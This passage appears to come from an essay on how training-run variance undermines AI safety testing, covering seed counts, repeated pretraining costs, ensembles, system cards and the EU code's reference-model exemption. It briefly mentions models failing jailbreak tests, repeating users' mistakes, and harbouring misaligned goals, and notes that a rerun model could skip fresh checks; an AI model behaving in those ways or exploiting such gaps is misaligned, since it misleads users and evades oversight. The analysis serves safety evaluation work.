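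Three seeds are too few to show which method is better on average. Against the first attack, BECON's advantage was 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 8.6. The difference in consistency is more convincing because it is large and appeared with both attacks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the tests that BECON, their own method, had lost, so most of its leads in the same comparison still rest on one seed.

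### What repeated training costs

Full pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 A100-hours, so the 1,497 runs needed to catch a one-in-500 fault would occupy 10,000 A100 chips for about three months. The leading models are much larger, so repeating their runs that many times would take even more computing time.

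The ten models had similar abilities. At the end of training, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense with about 10,000 questions. It was 0.87 points on a science test and 1.75 on a set of 164 programming problems, where each problem is worth 0.6 points. One run is therefore a good guide to how capable the next will be on average, but the tests did not cover safety.

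Shortening a test to fund more training runs can backfire. Madaan and colleagues scored their models on the full HellaSwag test and on 100 of its questions that other researchers had chosen to represent the whole. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points on the full test and 2.06 points on the shorter one, so the shorter test would have hidden most of the differences that extra runs could reveal.

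### Cheaper substitutes

Developers can instead train many small models. These may be a fair guide to whether runs differ at all, since Chang and colleagues found similar differences in jailbreak failures between runs at three sizes up to 1 billion weights. But a small model cannot show a behaviour it is not yet capable of. On the usual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Madaan and colleagues' models still scored no better than guessing after 210 billion tokens, while a model with 13 billion weights improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. Repeating the smaller run would only have confirmed that the model could not do the task. A goal that depends on a model understanding its own training could be missing from small models for the same reason.

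A developer could also repeat only post-training. Chang and colleagues estimate that the pretraining run accounts for 32 percent of the variance in overall failure rates and the post-training seed for 19 percent. If so, repeating only post-training would reveal 19/51, or 37 percent, of the variance between full runs of one recipe. A developer who treated this as all of the variance would underestimate the standard deviation by about 40 percent, although the shares are uncertain. Repeating post-training would reveal even less about which requests a model fails on, because models with the same base failed on almost the same ones.

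For the same reason, a developer can keep test results useful for longer by building each new assistant on the same well-tested base model. Each assistant still needs its own tests, since further training can change how often a model refuses, as it did for Lu and colleagues' two copies. Every assistant also inherits the base model's faults, and the uncertainty returns when the developer pretrains a new base model.

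Averaging the weights of several runs gives a single model, but this works only when no high loss barrier separates them. Separate pretraining runs usually end in different basins, so their average would probably perform badly. Averaging is more likely to work for models fine-tuned from the same base. Even among these, it is least likely to work when the models have learned different rules, as with the BERT models that did well on HANS and those that did badly.

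An ensemble avoids this problem by averaging the models' predictions instead of their weights. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83 percent of the improvement in loss. The developer still has to train all eight first. Kim and colleagues measured loss and ability, but did not test whether ensembles refuse harmful requests more consistently.

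Ensembles also amplify whatever most runs do, whether or not it is right. Suppose each geography model has a one-in-three chance of learning to correct users, and an ensemble answers by majority vote. An ensemble of three would correct users in 26 percent of cases, and an ensemble of 15 in 9 percent. The larger ensemble is more predictable but also more likely to repeat the user's mistake.

### What developers and regulators rely on

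Developers' safety reports make claims about particular models. Anthropic, for example, describes its Claude Opus 4.5 model as "a broadly well-aligned model" based on tests of that model. For its first detailed alignment assessment, published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots from training. Snapshots can show when a behaviour appeared and whether it lasted. But snapshots from one run share the same initial weights and early training, so they count as a single run in the sample-size formula.

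Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also compares it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The card reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison therefore supplements tests of Opus 5 rather than replacing them.

European rules let developers rely on an earlier model to a limited extent. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. This part concerns only the European Commission's "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with an acceptable risk:

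- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped. A model that meets the conditions does not need testing by independent outside evaluators, and the developer does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

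This approach makes most sense for misuse, because a model that lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon cannot provide that knowledge under any jailbreak. The approach is weaker for risks that depend on a model's goals. The required scores measure abilities, which Madaan and colleagues found to be fairly repeatable. Differences in tendencies such as misalignment count only if the developer knows about them. A model from a second run of the same recipe could therefore meet all three conditions before anyone had checked whether it fails on different requests from the first model.

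The code does ask for "reproducibility", but the term refers to consistent results from repeated tests, not from repeated training. Repeating tests is worthwhile because scores can vary widely. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, and the standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest swings on short mathematics tests. But repeated tests of one model cannot show how much the model from another training run would differ.

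A regulator could partly account for this without requiring developers to repeat pretraining. The three conditions are the same for a new model built on the reference model's base and for one pretrained from scratch. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that earlier safety tests are a much better guide to a model built on the same base, so the case for new outside tests is stronger when a model is pretrained from scratch.
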